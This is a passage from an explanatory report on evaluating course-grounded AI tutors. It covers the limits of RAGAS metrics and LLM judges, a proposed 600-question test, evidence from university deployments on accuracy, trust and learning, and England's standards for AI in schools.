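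The unsupported claim is true, but the score would still be 0.8 if the tutor had written 50 °C, because the judge checks claims only against the passage. The unsupported claim is also the only one the student asked for. Padding the answer with five more claims copied from the page would raise the score to 0.9 without making the answer any better.

RAGAS handles refusals badly. *ragR* (2026), which describes a version of RAGAS for the programming language R, points out that "I don't know" contains no factual claim to check, but in practice the software may still penalise it. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, ran RAGAS on twenty answers from an assistant whose reference material often covered only part of the question. All twenty scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. The software counted advice, simple arithmetic and statements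 like "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A school that used this score to choose between tutors could reject one that admits when the book has no answer.

Developers usually report other scores alongside faithfulness.

Answer relevance measures whether the answer addresses the question. A model reads only the answer and writes several questions it might answer (three by default, according to *Response Relevancy*, a page of the Ragas documentation). The score is the average cosine similarity between these questions and the student's real one. This involves no fact-checking, so "about 70 °C" and "about 50 °C" would score about the same.

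Context precision measures whether the search put useful passages near the top. For each useful passage, the program calculates what share of the results up to and including that passage are useful, then averages these shares. If the first and third passages are useful, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If the second and third are, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58. Useless passages after the last useful one don't lower the score, as *ragR* notes, so one useful passage followed by seven irrelevant ones scores a perfect 1.

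Context recall measures whether the search found everything needed. The judge splits a reference answer, preferably one written by a teacher, into claims and works out what share of them the passages support. If the reference answer is "about 70 °C, because the air pressure is lower", the passage supports one of its two claims and recall is 0.5.

The faithfulness score depends on how well the search works as well as on how well the model uses its passages. In a test with 500 general-knowledge questions, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that worsening the search lowered RAGAS faithfulness by 19.3 percentage points, and weakening the model that writes the answers lowered it by 15.9. A developer therefore can't tell from a low score which of the two to repair.

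### KITE's 0.85 and 0.45

The developers of KITE, the tutor for an introductory AI course, wrote 109 test questions from the course's slides and textbook. Jain and colleagues used RAGAS to score the tutor's answers to 58 of them, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Faithfulness averaged 0.85, but factual correctness, which compares the tutor's answer with one an instructor had verified, averaged 0.45.

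Jain and colleagues suspect that KITE's score is low because of how it is measured. They argue that long explanations in KITE's own words score lower when compared with a single short reference answer, but add that their evaluation can't isolate the cause.

The score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the tutor's claims that appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the tutor's. In an example from Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, the reference gives the Eiffel Tower's location and height, but the answer gives only its location. The answer is entirely true and scores 0.67. Extra detail that isn't in the reference also lowers the score, as do real mistakes, so a true answer and one with a mistake can get the same score.

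| Tutor's answer | Reference answer | Claims in common | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 claims, all true | 2 claims | 2 | 29% | 100% | 0.44 |
| 4 claims, 2 of them false | 5 claims | 2 | 50% | 40% | 0.44 |

The first answer is a good, full explanation. The second is half wrong and leaves out most of what the instructor wanted. Either kind of answer could produce KITE's average, so the explanation is possible but unproven. Rewording alone is a less convincing explanation than extra detail, since the judge is supposed to compare meanings. Publishing precision and recall separately, which the software can do, would largely settle the question. High recall with low precision would support the explanation, while low recall would mean that KITE often left out what the instructor expected.

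Jain and colleagues prefer answer similarity, which compares the vectors of the two answers. The average score was 0.76. This seems a poor substitute, because "The lowest point is (3, 2)" and "The lowest point is (3, −2)" would have very similar vectors, although one is wrong.

The published score for answer correctness also doesn't match its formula. It is supposed to be 75% factual correctness and 25% similarity, which gives 0.53, but the paper reports 0.64. Perhaps the software calculated factual correctness a second time with different settings, in which case the same answers scored about 0.60 on one run and 0.45 on the other.

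The faithfulness score also has a margin of error. Its standard deviation was 0.21, so the standard error is 0.21/√58, or about 0.028. Two standard errors on either side of the score give a 95% range of roughly 0.79 to 0.90. This range accounts only for chance in which questions the developers chose. It doesn't account for mistakes by the judge, and it doesn't apply to other courses or to the vaguer questions that students type.

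An average also doesn't show how errors are spread across answers. If two-thirds of a tutor's answers were fully supported and the rest had support for only 55% of their claims, the mean would be 0.85 and the standard deviation 0.21. Another tutor would have nearly the same figures if four of its answers had almost no support and the other 54 scored 0.91. A developer could track down the second tutor's four bad answers, but the first tutor would mislead students a little in a third of its answers.

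The remaining 51 questions asked for procedures, such as tracing an algorithm by hand. KITE replies to these with hints, which RAGAS isn't designed to score, so its developers had a weaker model play the student. Experts judged that 24 of the 27 answers that weren't already right improved after KITE's feedback. This test measured whether the hints helped but not whether they were faithful to the course, even though such questions are much of what KITE is for.

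### A "hallucination-free" tutor and a tutor in three courses

Ostrowska, Kukla and colleagues (2026), in *From Surface Learning to Deep Understanding*, describe an assistant for Moodle, a widely used online course platform. In the summary, they promise "hallucination-free education" and report faithfulness of up to 0.97, but in the conclusion they list systems "fully free from hallucination" as future work.

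The 0.97 came from tuning the assistant for science and technology courses, with short passages of 512 characters. The average was 0.98 for humanities, with longer passages. Ostrowska and colleagues also tested the three modes that students choose between. Quick Answer had the highest faithfulness, at 0.92, and Exam Coach had the highest answer relevance, at 0.82. Deep Understanding scored low on relevance because it is designed to reply with guiding questions.

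None of these scores means "hallucination-free". At 0.97, about one claim in 33 has no support. If unsupported claims were spread randomly, about a quarter of ten-claim answers would contain at least one, and at 0.92 more than half would. In practice, they probably cluster in fewer answers, and some unsupported claims will be true. The paper doesn't name the model that judged the answers. It also doesn't give the number of questions, which readers would need to calculate a margin of error.

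Scores look much worse for LEA, a tutor at Abertay University in Dundee. In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) asked it 660 questions across three courses.

| Course | Questions | Faithfulness (95% range) | Context recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, master's | 322 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 0.61 |
| Data structures, undergraduate | 180 | 0.61 (0.55–0.66) | 0.40 |
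| Human psychology, master's | 158 | 0.50 (0.44–0.56) | 0.56 |

Faithfulness was clearly lower only in the psychology course; the gap between the two computing courses could be chance. Rumble and colleagues suggest that the instructions for writing answers, which they had tuned on the machine learning course, suited psychology badly. But they also wrote the questions from each course's learning objectives without checking that the source collection covered those objectives. When it didn't, even a correct answer from stored knowledge lowered the score, so part of the drop may reflect gaps in the psychology material. They suggest that teachers could use low scores to find objectives that the course materials don't cover.

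The context recall column shows how much the scores depend on the details of the method. No teacher had written reference answers, so Rumble and colleagues used LEA's own answers as the reference. Context recall then measures the share of LEA's answer that the passages support, which is almost the same as faithfulness. Yet the two scores differ by 0.2 for data structures, and the lowest-scoring course is different on each measure. One difference in method is that the recall check judged whole sentences, while the faithfulness check judged single claims. That might explain why recall was lower in the computing courses, but not why it was higher in psychology.

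### Why scores from different tutors can't be ranked

Ranking the tutors by their scores could easily give the wrong order. The Moodle assistant scored highest at 0.97, followed by KITE at 0.85 and then LEA. But KITE's developers took their questions from the slides and textbook, so the material contained the answers, while some of LEA's questions may have had no answer in its files. LEA might score higher than KITE if each were tested on the other's questions.

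The scores also depend on how the tutor teaches. A tutor that only quotes the book will score close to 1 even if its students learn nothing. If a tutor makes up a numerical example, as a good teacher would, every invented number lowers its score. Long answers that restate the passage score higher than short ones that go straight to a difficult point. Giving the model more passages makes it more likely that one of them supports a claim. Scores also depend on the judge, its prompt and how it splits sentences, which can all differ between studies.

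A faithfulness score is more useful for comparing two versions of one tutor on the same questions, with the same judge and settings. Even then, a developer should read the answers whose scores changed the most.

### Checking citations

RAGAS compares each claim with all the passages the tutor received, but students see a claim with a link to one page. That link may lead nowhere, to a page on another subject, or to a page on the right subject that doesn't support the claim. For example, a tutor might write "Water always boils at 100 °C" and link to a passage that says water boils at 100 °C only at sea level.

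Ordinary program code can check that a link works and that the quoted words are on the page, but these checks don't guarantee that the source supports the reply. Shapiro and Lindemann had an AI agent review CourseChat's replies to ten requests about a textbook. Every citation led to its source, but only three replies were fully supported. One was partly supported, two contradicted the source, and in the other four cases the search had missed available evidence. Shapiro and Lindemann chose the requests to find problems, so three in ten isn't an estimate of CourseChat's usual performance.

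The ALCE benchmark scores correctness, fluency and citation quality separately. The systems tested on it produced citations but still left some claims without adequate support.

*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) includes a similar measure, CiteF1, which compares each claim with the sources cited for it. A school could do a simple version by hand. Suppose an answer makes five claims, four of them have a citation, and three of those citations support their claims. Then 75% of the citations support their claims, but only 60% of all the claims have a supporting citation. The second figure matters more, because a tutor can score 100% on the first by citing a source for one easily supported claim and none for the rest.

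Some claims can only be checked by reading two pages together. For example, one page may say that a parabola's lowest point is at x = −b/2a, while another gives the condition that a is positive. In its version of RAGAS, *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* checks each claim against one document at a time because of limits on how much text the judge can read. This kind of check could reject a correct claim that combines two pages. It could also accept the rule stated without its condition, because the page containing the rule supports it.

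### How far to trust a model judge

All of these scores depend on the judge, so its judgments need to be checked against people's. Es and colleagues ran such a check with 50 recent Wikipedia pages. For each page, ChatGPT answered a question once with the page and once without it, and two people chose the more faithful answer. RAGAS agreed with them 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT was simply asked to mark each answer out of ten. This supports splitting answers into claims. But it is fairly easy to tell an answer based on the page from one written without it, and agreement on this task doesn't show that a score of 0.85 means 85% of the claims have support.

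More recent judges have also done well on that harder task. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, two people scored the faithfulness of 50 answers to general questions, and the scores from RAGAS with GPT-5.1 correlated closely with both sets (above 0.77, where 1 is perfect). The RAGAS scores were slightly higher, by 0.02 than one person's and by 0.06 than the other's.

An AI judge can give nearly the same average score as human raters and still disagree with them about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about university policies. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave it an average of 1.63 for groundedness and GPT-5.4 gave it 1.67. But their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.40. For correctness, kappa was 0.14, and GPT-5.4 gave clearly higher scores than the human raters. Such a judge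 may be good enough to estimate a tutor's average score, but a developer can't rely on it to pick out the bad answers.

High agreement can also mislead when most claims are faithful. Suppose a teacher and a judge each check 100 claims and reject five, with only one rejected claim in common. They agree on 92 claims, although the judge found only one of the teacher's five errors. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0.16. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports 96% agreement between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the faithfulness of Romanian answers. That is encouraging, but it would be more informative with the number of errors each found.

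Kappa, by contrast, can be close to zero even when raters give nearly the same scores. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people gave a system's answers an average of 4.78 out of 5 for faithfulness, but a measure similar to kappa put their agreement at just 0.01. This happened because nearly every rating was at the top of the scale, which left almost no variation for the measure to use. A check of a judge therefore needs a good number of bad answers, which the tester can create if necessary by adding errors to good ones.

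Errors by the judge can matter more than the choice of questions. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared model judges with a person who had labelled 492 sentences from summaries as faithful or not. The best judge disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the weakest on up to 29%. If KITE's judge got 10% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported claims wrong, a tutor with 94% of its claims supported would score 0.85. If the judge instead accepted half of all unsupported claims and made no other mistakes, a tutor with only 70% of its claims supported would get the same score. The range from 70% to 94% is more than twice as wide as the range from 0.79 to 0.90 that comes from sampling.

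A judge can also fill gaps from its own stored knowledge, as a tutor can. An example in Ragas' *Context Recall* checks whether "Paris is the capital of France" supports the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The sentence doesn't mention the tower, but the example lists a perfect score of 1.0. School topics are familiar to every large model, so this error may be common when a judge checks a tutor against a textbook.

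*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) lists other, better-known biases: a preference for longer answers and possibly for models from the same developer. It adds that GPT-4 tended to be too positive when judging feedback to students.

Changing the judge can change the result of a comparison. Mohammadi gave two models 30 sets of reference material, each with a three-part question, and scored every part. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 handled 54% of the parts properly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, Haiku scored 30% and Llama 32%. Sonnet found many more unsupported additions in both models' answers, so most of the difference between the judges' scores was probably due to Haiku's leniency. Haiku may also have favoured its own answers, but the data can't separate the two effects.

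The hardest errors to judge are small exaggerations. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material, the models almost stopped inventing answers to the parts it didn't cover. Most of the remaining errors were statements stronger than the source. For example, if the material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, a model would write that 6.5 was the score needed. Textbooks often use qualifiers such as "usually" and "at sea level", and leaving one out can make a correct answer wrong. In a blind check of 30 parts with a simple marking scheme, Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 28. After the scheme gained a category for answers that add something unsupported, they agreed on 18 of another 30. Mohammadi was wrong in five of the twelve disagreements, so people find these errors hard to judge too.

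Several studies compare judges with teachers or other course experts, mostly on qualities other than faithfulness. In *EduMod-LLM* (2025), the best judge exactly matched expert teaching assistants' ratings for factuality on close to 90% of 180 samples, and for relevance and style on over 70%. *ELBench* (2026) chose its judge by comparing candidates with experts on 300 responses. The chosen judge reached an average kappa of 0.83 on teaching quality, safe handling of risky requests and writing educational material. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) first calibrated its judge on 100 responses scored by one expert. These results are encouraging for judges with a detailed marking guide and a reference answer, but they don't show that a judge can tell whether a textbook page supports a sentence. *ragR* comes closer, because two people checked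 the claims in answers from an anatomy textbook against the retrieved passages, but they were told not to use any knowledge of the subject. A teacher would use that knowledge, and might notice that a claim the page seems to support omits a condition.

### A test for a school or developer

A school choosing a tutor needs a broader test than the 160-question check for updates, and could use 600 questions of five kinds. The last column shows how high the tutor's true error rate could still be if it made no mistakes on those questions.

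| Kind of question | Number | What the tutor should do | Possible error rate after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book answers it | 300 | Answer correctly, with support from the cited page | 1% |
| The book doesn't answer it, or answers only part | 100 | Say what is missing, and label anything it adds | 3% |
| The tester has altered a fact in the book | 60 | Give the altered fact, if its rule is to follow the book | 5% |
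| A method from a later course also works | 60 | Teach the course's method without calling the other one wrong | 5% |
| Exam-style, with a mark scheme | 80 | Give an answer that earns full marks | 4% |

The first 300 questions should cover every chapter and use students' own wording where possible. The next 100 should be about topics close to the course, since unrelated questions are too easy to refuse. For the questions about altered facts, the tester changes a copy of the source collection that students can't access, and asks each question before and after the change. In half of the questions about methods, the student can submit correct work that uses the later method, to test whether the tutor rejects it. Two teachers should mark the exam answers separately.

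The last column uses the rule that if n answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A tutor that gets 1% of questions wrong has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering 300 in a row correctly, so a perfect score on 300 questions doesn't quite rule out a 1% error rate. At that rate, 500 students who each ask ten questions a week would get 50 wrong answers between them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without an error. If the tutor instead gets 15 of the 300 wrong, the measured error rate is 5% and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

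These figures hold only if the questions are independent and resemble what students will ask. Thirty questions in ten wordings each don't count as 300 independent questions. Spreading the test over several days also helps, because Mohammadi found that models on their most predictable setting gave consistent answers within a day but not always between days. On one case, nine of ten runs agreed, and six days later all three runs gave the opposite answer.

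Marking 600 answers at two minutes each takes a teacher 20 hours. A model judge can reduce this if teachers check everything it rejects and a sample of what it accepts. Suppose the judge rejects 30 of the 300 answers to ordinary questions, and teachers confirm that 18 of the 30 are wrong. They then check a random 90 of the 270 accepted answers and find two more errors. That suggests about six errors among all 270, for a total of 24, or 8% of the 300 answers. Because the estimate of six is based on only two errors, the judge could have missed anywhere from two to about twenty. Checking more of the accepted answers would give a firmer figure.

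The marker should record correctness, faithfulness and curriculum fit separately for each answer, because in a combined score good citations could offset false statements. The school should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results, and repeat the teachers' check whenever the judge or the marking guide changes.

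## What has happened in real courses

Students in a real course ask their own questions, whereas the school or developer chooses the questions used to test a tutor before its release. Students can also copy the answers, ignore them or stop asking. Most published deployments of grounded tutors were at universities. They measured up to three outcomes, each of which needs its own evidence: whether the answers were accurate, whether students trusted them, and whether students learned more.

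### What students ask and when

Students mostly ask in the evening, about homework, and shortly before a deadline. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, analysed 12,060 conversations between a grounded assistant and 589 users in three computing courses at the Colorado School of Mines in spring 2024. Use stayed high from 6 pm to 1 am, when few staff are available, and usually peaked before exams. Homework accounted for 54% of conversations overall and 68% in the introductory course. Of all conversations, 86% ended within three exchanges, and in 21% the student opened the assistant and asked nothing.

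Deadlines had an even stronger effect in a signal processing course that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied in *Leveraging RAG-Enhanced Large Language Models for Engineering Education*. More than 70% of the questions came in the last two days before homework was due. A fault that appears the night before a deadline can therefore affect much of a class before a teacher notices.

A few students can also account for most of the use. TAsk (Teaching Assistant for Specialized Knowledge) answered emailed questions for nine weeks in a graduate course in biological chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania. Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues report in *Large Language Models for Education* (2025) that 5 of TAsk's 19 users accounted for 68% of the activity. About a quarter of all use fell on the day before an online quiz was due.

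Han and Emara (2026), in *Textbook-Embedded Virtual Teaching Assistant That Answers CS1 Questions With Verifiable Citations*, put a tutor inside the online textbook for a first-year programming course at the University of Toronto. Students asked more about concepts than about specific problems, and 78% of those surveyed said they were unlikely to use it for problem-solving, often because they worried about breaking academic integrity rules. The Colorado assistant had an official homework mode that gave hints instead of answers, which may have made students more comfortable asking.

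The setting also affects what students ask. *The Medium is the Message* compares questions put to a grounded assistant during lectures with questions asked live. Students asked the assistant for more definitions and followed up more often, perhaps because they weren't keeping anyone waiting.

Students rarely ask about anything outside the subject of the course. Liu and colleagues read 600 of the Colorado questions and found that nine (1.5%) were unrelated to it. But some questions about the subject have no answer in the course files. For example, a TAsk user asked about fluorescent molecules that the class hadn't discussed, and the answer was weaker than a human assistant's. The medical students who used NeuroBot TA complained about its limited scope for the same reason. None of these studies measured how often this happened, although a school needs that figure to decide how strictly its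 tutor should keep to the course files.

### How accurate the answers were

Three of the studies had people check a sample of answers that a tutor gave in or for a real course.

| Study | Answers checked | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Emara, programming | Not reported | 93% accurate, 83% complete, 89% with correct references |
| Liu and colleagues, computing | 600 | 92% correct and helpful, 2% with errors, 5.5% unhelpful or off the point |
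| Xie and colleagues, engineering | 260 | 94% factually accurate, 95% correct in judging the student's work |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each team defined accuracy differently. In Toronto, one of the course's teaching assistants checked the accuracy. In the Colorado study, four of the five researchers were affiliated with HiTA AI, the company that makes the assistant.

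The 116 engineering students had 27,242 exchanges with their tutor, or about 235 each. If 5.8% of all replies contained a factual error, as in the sample, the average student received about 14 such replies in a semester. This is a rough estimate, since the researchers sampled whole conversations and errors may cluster in a few of them.

Many of the errors were in calculations, which a textbook can't prevent. Nearly half of the wrong answers in Colorado contained a computational mistake. Xie and colleagues mostly blame the model's difficulty in checking numbers and specialist facts without other tools, and they plan to have a program check students' calculations step by step. For a physics or mathematics course, such a program might improve accuracy more than better search would.

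The right document can also be harder to find for real questions than for test questions. *EduMod-LLM* tested retrieval for Data 100, a large data science course at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI's Ada-002 embedding model put the right document first for only 46% of questions, compared with 79% for the school textbooks in KnowShiftQA. A method that followed the material's structure, such as chapters and problem numbers, reached 78%. The two collections differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason for a school to test retrieval on its own students' questions.

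TAsk is the only one of these tutors whose answers researchers compared blind with those of human teaching assistants. After the course ended, Perez and colleagues took 50 representative questions that students had asked and gave ten each to five current or former graduate students with teaching experience, who had up to 30 minutes per question. Fourteen people with graduate training in the subject then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing the source, with three scorers per answer.

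TAsk averaged 4.7 for correctness and 4.5 for understanding what the student wanted, compared with 4.5 and 4.2 for the human assistants. Scores on the other three criteria (sources, relevance and detail) did not differ significantly. In the published version of the study, Perez, Shimogawa and Chang (2026) add that the human assistants were better at tailoring answers to the course. Course material is supposed to give a tutor this advantage, so retrieval evidently didn't supply all of it.

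These results do not establish that TAsk is better than a teaching assistant. The differences are small, and all five assistants were authors of the paper. TAsk's heavy formatting made its answers easy to recognise, and the graders agreed less with each other about them than about the human answers. One assistant was given a long exam question that nobody could reasonably answer in half an hour. The published study reports 33 participants, but only the 19 in the usage figures seem to have asked anything.

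At Berkeley, course staff checked the tutor's replies before students saw them. Data 100 had 1,204 students and 59 staff in spring 2024. When a student posted a question on the course forum and agreed to receive AI help, a staff member could have a tutor called Edison draft a reply, then edit and post it. Miroyan and Mitra (2025), in *Analyzing Pedagogical Quality and Efficiency of LLM Responses with TA Feedback*, found that most edits were deletions that improved the teaching style. Fewer dealt with factual errors or irrelevant material. *Oversight in Action* (2024) reports that an instructor using another forum tool adopted 95 of its drafts. More than half needed fewer than ten edits, and most edits again removed text.

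This suggests that the drafts were usually accurate but said too much. On a homework question, an accurate reply can still do harm by giving away the solution. But edits are an imperfect measure of accuracy, because staff may overlook errors and the 95 drafts exclude any that the instructor rejected. Review also reduces the tutor's main advantage, immediate replies, since a student who posts at midnight may have to wait until morning for an approved reply.

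### Whether students trusted the tutor

Students generally trusted these tutors, but the surveys are small and attract people who like the tool. Rumble and colleagues offered LEA to all 41 students in a master's course in machine learning at Abertay University. Eight answered the survey, and five of those had used LEA in only one or two sessions. All eight trusted it to provide accurate information, but three also agreed with a statement that they did *not* trust the information in its chat mode. Rumble and colleagues think these three tended to agree with whatever the survey said, though they accept that eight replies are too few to be sure.

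The model judge found no support for nearly a third of LEA's claims on this course, so the students' confidence doesn't show that LEA was reliable. Even if many of those claims were true, a student who trusts the tutor because it uses course material would probably expect more of its claims to come from that material.

In the study by Perez and colleagues, TAsk's users generally thought its answers were correct, but expert graders found errors in some of them. The course's teachers also noticed significant errors in coursework that students appeared to have copied word for word from TAsk.

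Citations help only if students follow them. In *Disdoc*, Doney tested a grounded assistant in a 340-student computer systems course at Virginia Tech. Students found it helpful, especially for assignments, but rarely clicked on its links. Doney suggests this was because they were satisfied with the answers and the extracts shown beside them. That may well be true, but satisfied students who don't check are the most likely to accept a convincing mistake. In Toronto, the references were wrong in 11% of the checked answers, and students would have had to open the links to find out.

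In the Toronto survey, 89% of students said the assistant was helpful, but the paper doesn't give the number who answered. Students could find an answer helpful because it explained a difficult idea or because it helped them finish the homework faster.

LEA's survey revealed faults that earlier tests had missed. In more than 14,000 interactions that its developers ran with simulated students, LEA's feedback met their target for adapting to the learner. But only three of the eight real students surveyed agreed that it adapted well when they said they were unsure. One student got past its questions by pasting the tutor's own text back as the answer. Two reported that the quiz kept repeating questions, and one of them said this made it unusable.

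### Whether students learned more

*How to Build an Adaptive AI Tutor for Any Course* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports the strongest result on learning, from a randomised trial with 76 first-year university students who had never studied finance. The students studied lecture notes from an MIT finance course for three hours, then used a tutor for 45 minutes. For half of them, the tutor used ordinary embedding search. For the rest, it also searched a graph, checked by a finance lecturer, of the concepts in the notes. On a ten-point multiple-choice test, the graph group averaged 6.37 and the other group 4.71.

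Dividing the 1.66 difference between the groups by the standard deviation of their scores, about 1.93 for both, gives an effect size of 0.86. This is large, but with 38 students in each group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.3.

Both tutors used the same notes, so the trial compares two ways of searching them. The ordinary version gave the model the five best-matching passages. The graph version also followed every link from its best matches as far as it led, and may have given the model most of the lecture. This makes the comparison unclear, because students might have done equally well with the ordinary tutor if it had given the model more text. The trial also covered only one session on one set of notes, and didn't later test what students remembered.

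Short trials may overstate how much an AI tutor helps over a semester. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (Wright, 2027) cites an analysis of 24 randomised studies of AI chatbots, which found larger effects from short interventions than from long ones.

The engineering study lasted a full semester but was not randomised. In both courses, students who used the tutor for more than three-quarters of the homework assignments had final grades about a third of a standard deviation higher than students who didn't use it. In signal processing, however, students who used it for only one or two assignments averaged 2.67 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.94 for non-users.

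Xie and colleagues suggest that a little use isn't enough to produce a benefit, but they warn that motivated students may use the tutor more. Comparing all users with all non-users avoids sorting students by how much they persisted. Based on the published group averages, users in signal processing had a mean grade of 3.00 and non-users 2.94, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In circuit analysis the means were 94.3% and 92.3%, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. These differences are much smaller than those for frequent users, and students who volunteered for the tutor may already have differed from the rest.

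In the TAsk study, Perez and colleagues classified students' questions by the kind of thinking involved, from recalling facts to evaluating and creating. Frequent users submitted significantly fewer of the more demanding questions than infrequent users did. The researchers see a risk that students let the tutor do the thinking. But frequent users may have been asking about quizzes, or students who already found the course hard may have needed more help with the basics. The study didn't test whether the tutor improved learning.

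### School pupils

There is much less evidence about schools. *Design and Implementation of an AI Teaching Assistant for Enhancing Students' Self-Study* (2026) reports an experiment in tenth-grade biology in Vietnam, in which a class with a customised AI assistant averaged 7.84 on its midterm exam and a control class averaged 6.97. The effect size was 0.86, by coincidence the same as in the finance trial.

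The class with the assistant also followed a teaching plan that moved pupils gradually from teacher-led lessons to independent work. The plan alone, or other differences between the two classes, might have raised the scores. A customised assistant also doesn't necessarily answer from a textbook, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of grounding.

Results from universities may not carry over to schools, because the analysis of 24 studies that Wright cites found stronger effects in higher education. Most of the university courses were also in computing, engineering or science, so schools have almost no evidence about tutors for history or literature. Rumble and colleagues cite a review of 86 studies of tutoring systems in which 52% dealt with science, technology, engineering or mathematics and only 9% with social science.

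*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, concludes that published research on AI tutoring lags behind its use. AI-led tutoring does not yet have the kind of evidence that supports frequent, consistent human tutoring. The brief adds that results depend as much on how teachers or parents build the software into pupils' work as on the software itself.

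### Whether grounding makes the difference

None of these deployments compared students using a tutor with the course material to students using the same tutor without it, so they cannot show whether grounding improves learning.

| Study | What it compared | Why it can't isolate grounding |
|---|---|---|
| TAsk | Answers from the tutor and from human assistants | A person differs from a tutor in much more than sources |
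| Edison | Drafts before and after staff edited them | Edison used course material for all its drafts |
| Toronto assistant | Three ways of searching the course material | All three used the same material |
| LEA | Students' ratings, with no other group | Nobody used another tutor |
| Finance trial | Graph search and ordinary search | Both tutors used the same notes |
| Engineering tutor | Users and non-users | Non-users had no course tutor at all |

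Two studies, by Levonian et al. and Chen et al., compared answers with and without a textbook. They measured which answers adults preferred and how closely answers matched a reference answer, but they didn't measure learning. It seems reasonable to expect better answers to help students, but no result here establishes that they do, or by how much.

Comparing a grounded tutor with no tutor can't show whether the grounding helps, because general chatbots can also improve results. Rumble and colleagues cite an analysis of 35 experiments with 4,193 participants, in which ChatGPT raised learning outcomes by about 0.67 standard deviations. In nearly all of those experiments, students used it as an extra resource, not as a structured tutor. Wright cites a materials science course in which a grounded chatbot improved measured learning, but we would need to know how students did with the same chatbot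 without the course files to attribute the improvement to grounding.

The missing experiment, a comparison of a grounded tutor with a good general model, would need a lot of students. A common rule of thumb is that, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number of students in each group should be about 16 divided by the square of the effect size. With 38 students per group, the finance trial could reliably detect an effect of about 0.65. The extra benefit of grounding could easily be smaller. If it were 0.2, each group would need about 400 students, more than most single courses have.

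The test should also include topics where the course differs from common knowledge, because on ordinary topics a strong model might give both groups nearly the same answers.

### Why a faithful tutor may not help students learn

Wright's own study shows that a tutor can become more faithful to its source material, but it provides no evidence about learning. It compared two ways of organising material from a machine learning course at the University of Virginia. One used ordinary retrieval, which split the material into 21 passages and gave the model the best five. In the other, a language model first rewrote the material as a wiki of 12 linked pages that cited the original lectures and readings. Claude Opus 5 answered 59 questions with each version. GPT-5 mini scored each answer out of ten and judged whether the text Claude received supported every claim.

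| Questions | Retrieval: mark | Retrieval: fully supported | Wiki: mark | Wiki: fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a single page (45) | 9.33 | 87% | 9.96 | 98% |
| Across several pages (14) | 8.14 | 64% | 9.93 | 100% |
| All (59) | 9.05 | 81% | 9.95 | 98% |

The wiki did better, particularly on questions that connected different parts of the course. Better search alone would not have closed the gap, because in 9 of the 11 retrieval answers with unsupported claims, the model had received relevant passages and added details of its own. Wright suggests that isolated extracts lead a model to fill in the surrounding context.

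The comparison favoured the wiki, however, because the model always received the same wiki sections, which covered every question, so the search could not miss the relevant material. This would be harder to arrange for a whole textbook. A model also wrote the wiki, so a mistake in it could count as support for a wrong answer.

No students took part. Wright warns teachers not to treat a high mark from an AI judge as evidence of good teaching. When nearly every answer gets more than nine out of ten, the marks don't show whether a tutor builds lasting understanding or only writes what the marking guide rewards.

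In one of Wright's examples, students learn early in the course to fit a line to data by minimising the squared error, which measures how far the line's predictions are from the true values. About five weeks later, they learn that regression trees use the same quantity to decide where to split the data. The tree lecture rarely mentions "squared-error loss" by name, so ordinary search may miss the connection, but a wiki page can link the two topics.

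Wright expects such links to help, and cites research showing that people remember a concept better when they return to it after a delay and have to recall it. But if the tutor explains the connection, the student only has to read it. Suppose a student asks how a regression tree chooses a split. One tutor replies that it minimises the squared error from week two. Another asks, "What did we minimise when we fitted a line?" A judge can check the explanation against the lecture and give it a perfect faithfulness score. The question gets no credit because it contains no claim to check, even though it prompts the student to recall the idea.

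A tutor's questions help only if students answer them, and a student with homework due in an hour may not want to. In Colorado, the assistant ended about 11% of the sampled conversations with a question. Students in the two more advanced courses ignored around 70% of these questions, while those in the introductory course answered about 46%.

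## What governments require and how they plan to test it

Few schools have time to test a tutor on 600 questions, let alone run a trial, so they depend partly on what governments require of suppliers. Governments have so far focused more on safety than on whether a tutor's answers are correct and fit the course.

### England's product safety standards

In January 2025, England's Department for Education (DfE) published standards for AI products in schools and colleges, according to *Generative AI* (2025), the UK government web page that introduces them. An update on 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

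The standards are guidance, mainly for developers and suppliers. The full text, DfE's *Generative AI*, sets out what suppliers "should" do or what the department "expects" of them, but sets no penalty for those that don't comply. Many sections also list laws that apply anyway, such as those on data protection. The government can still make the standards binding through its own contracts, and it requires every tool in its AI tutoring programme to meet them.

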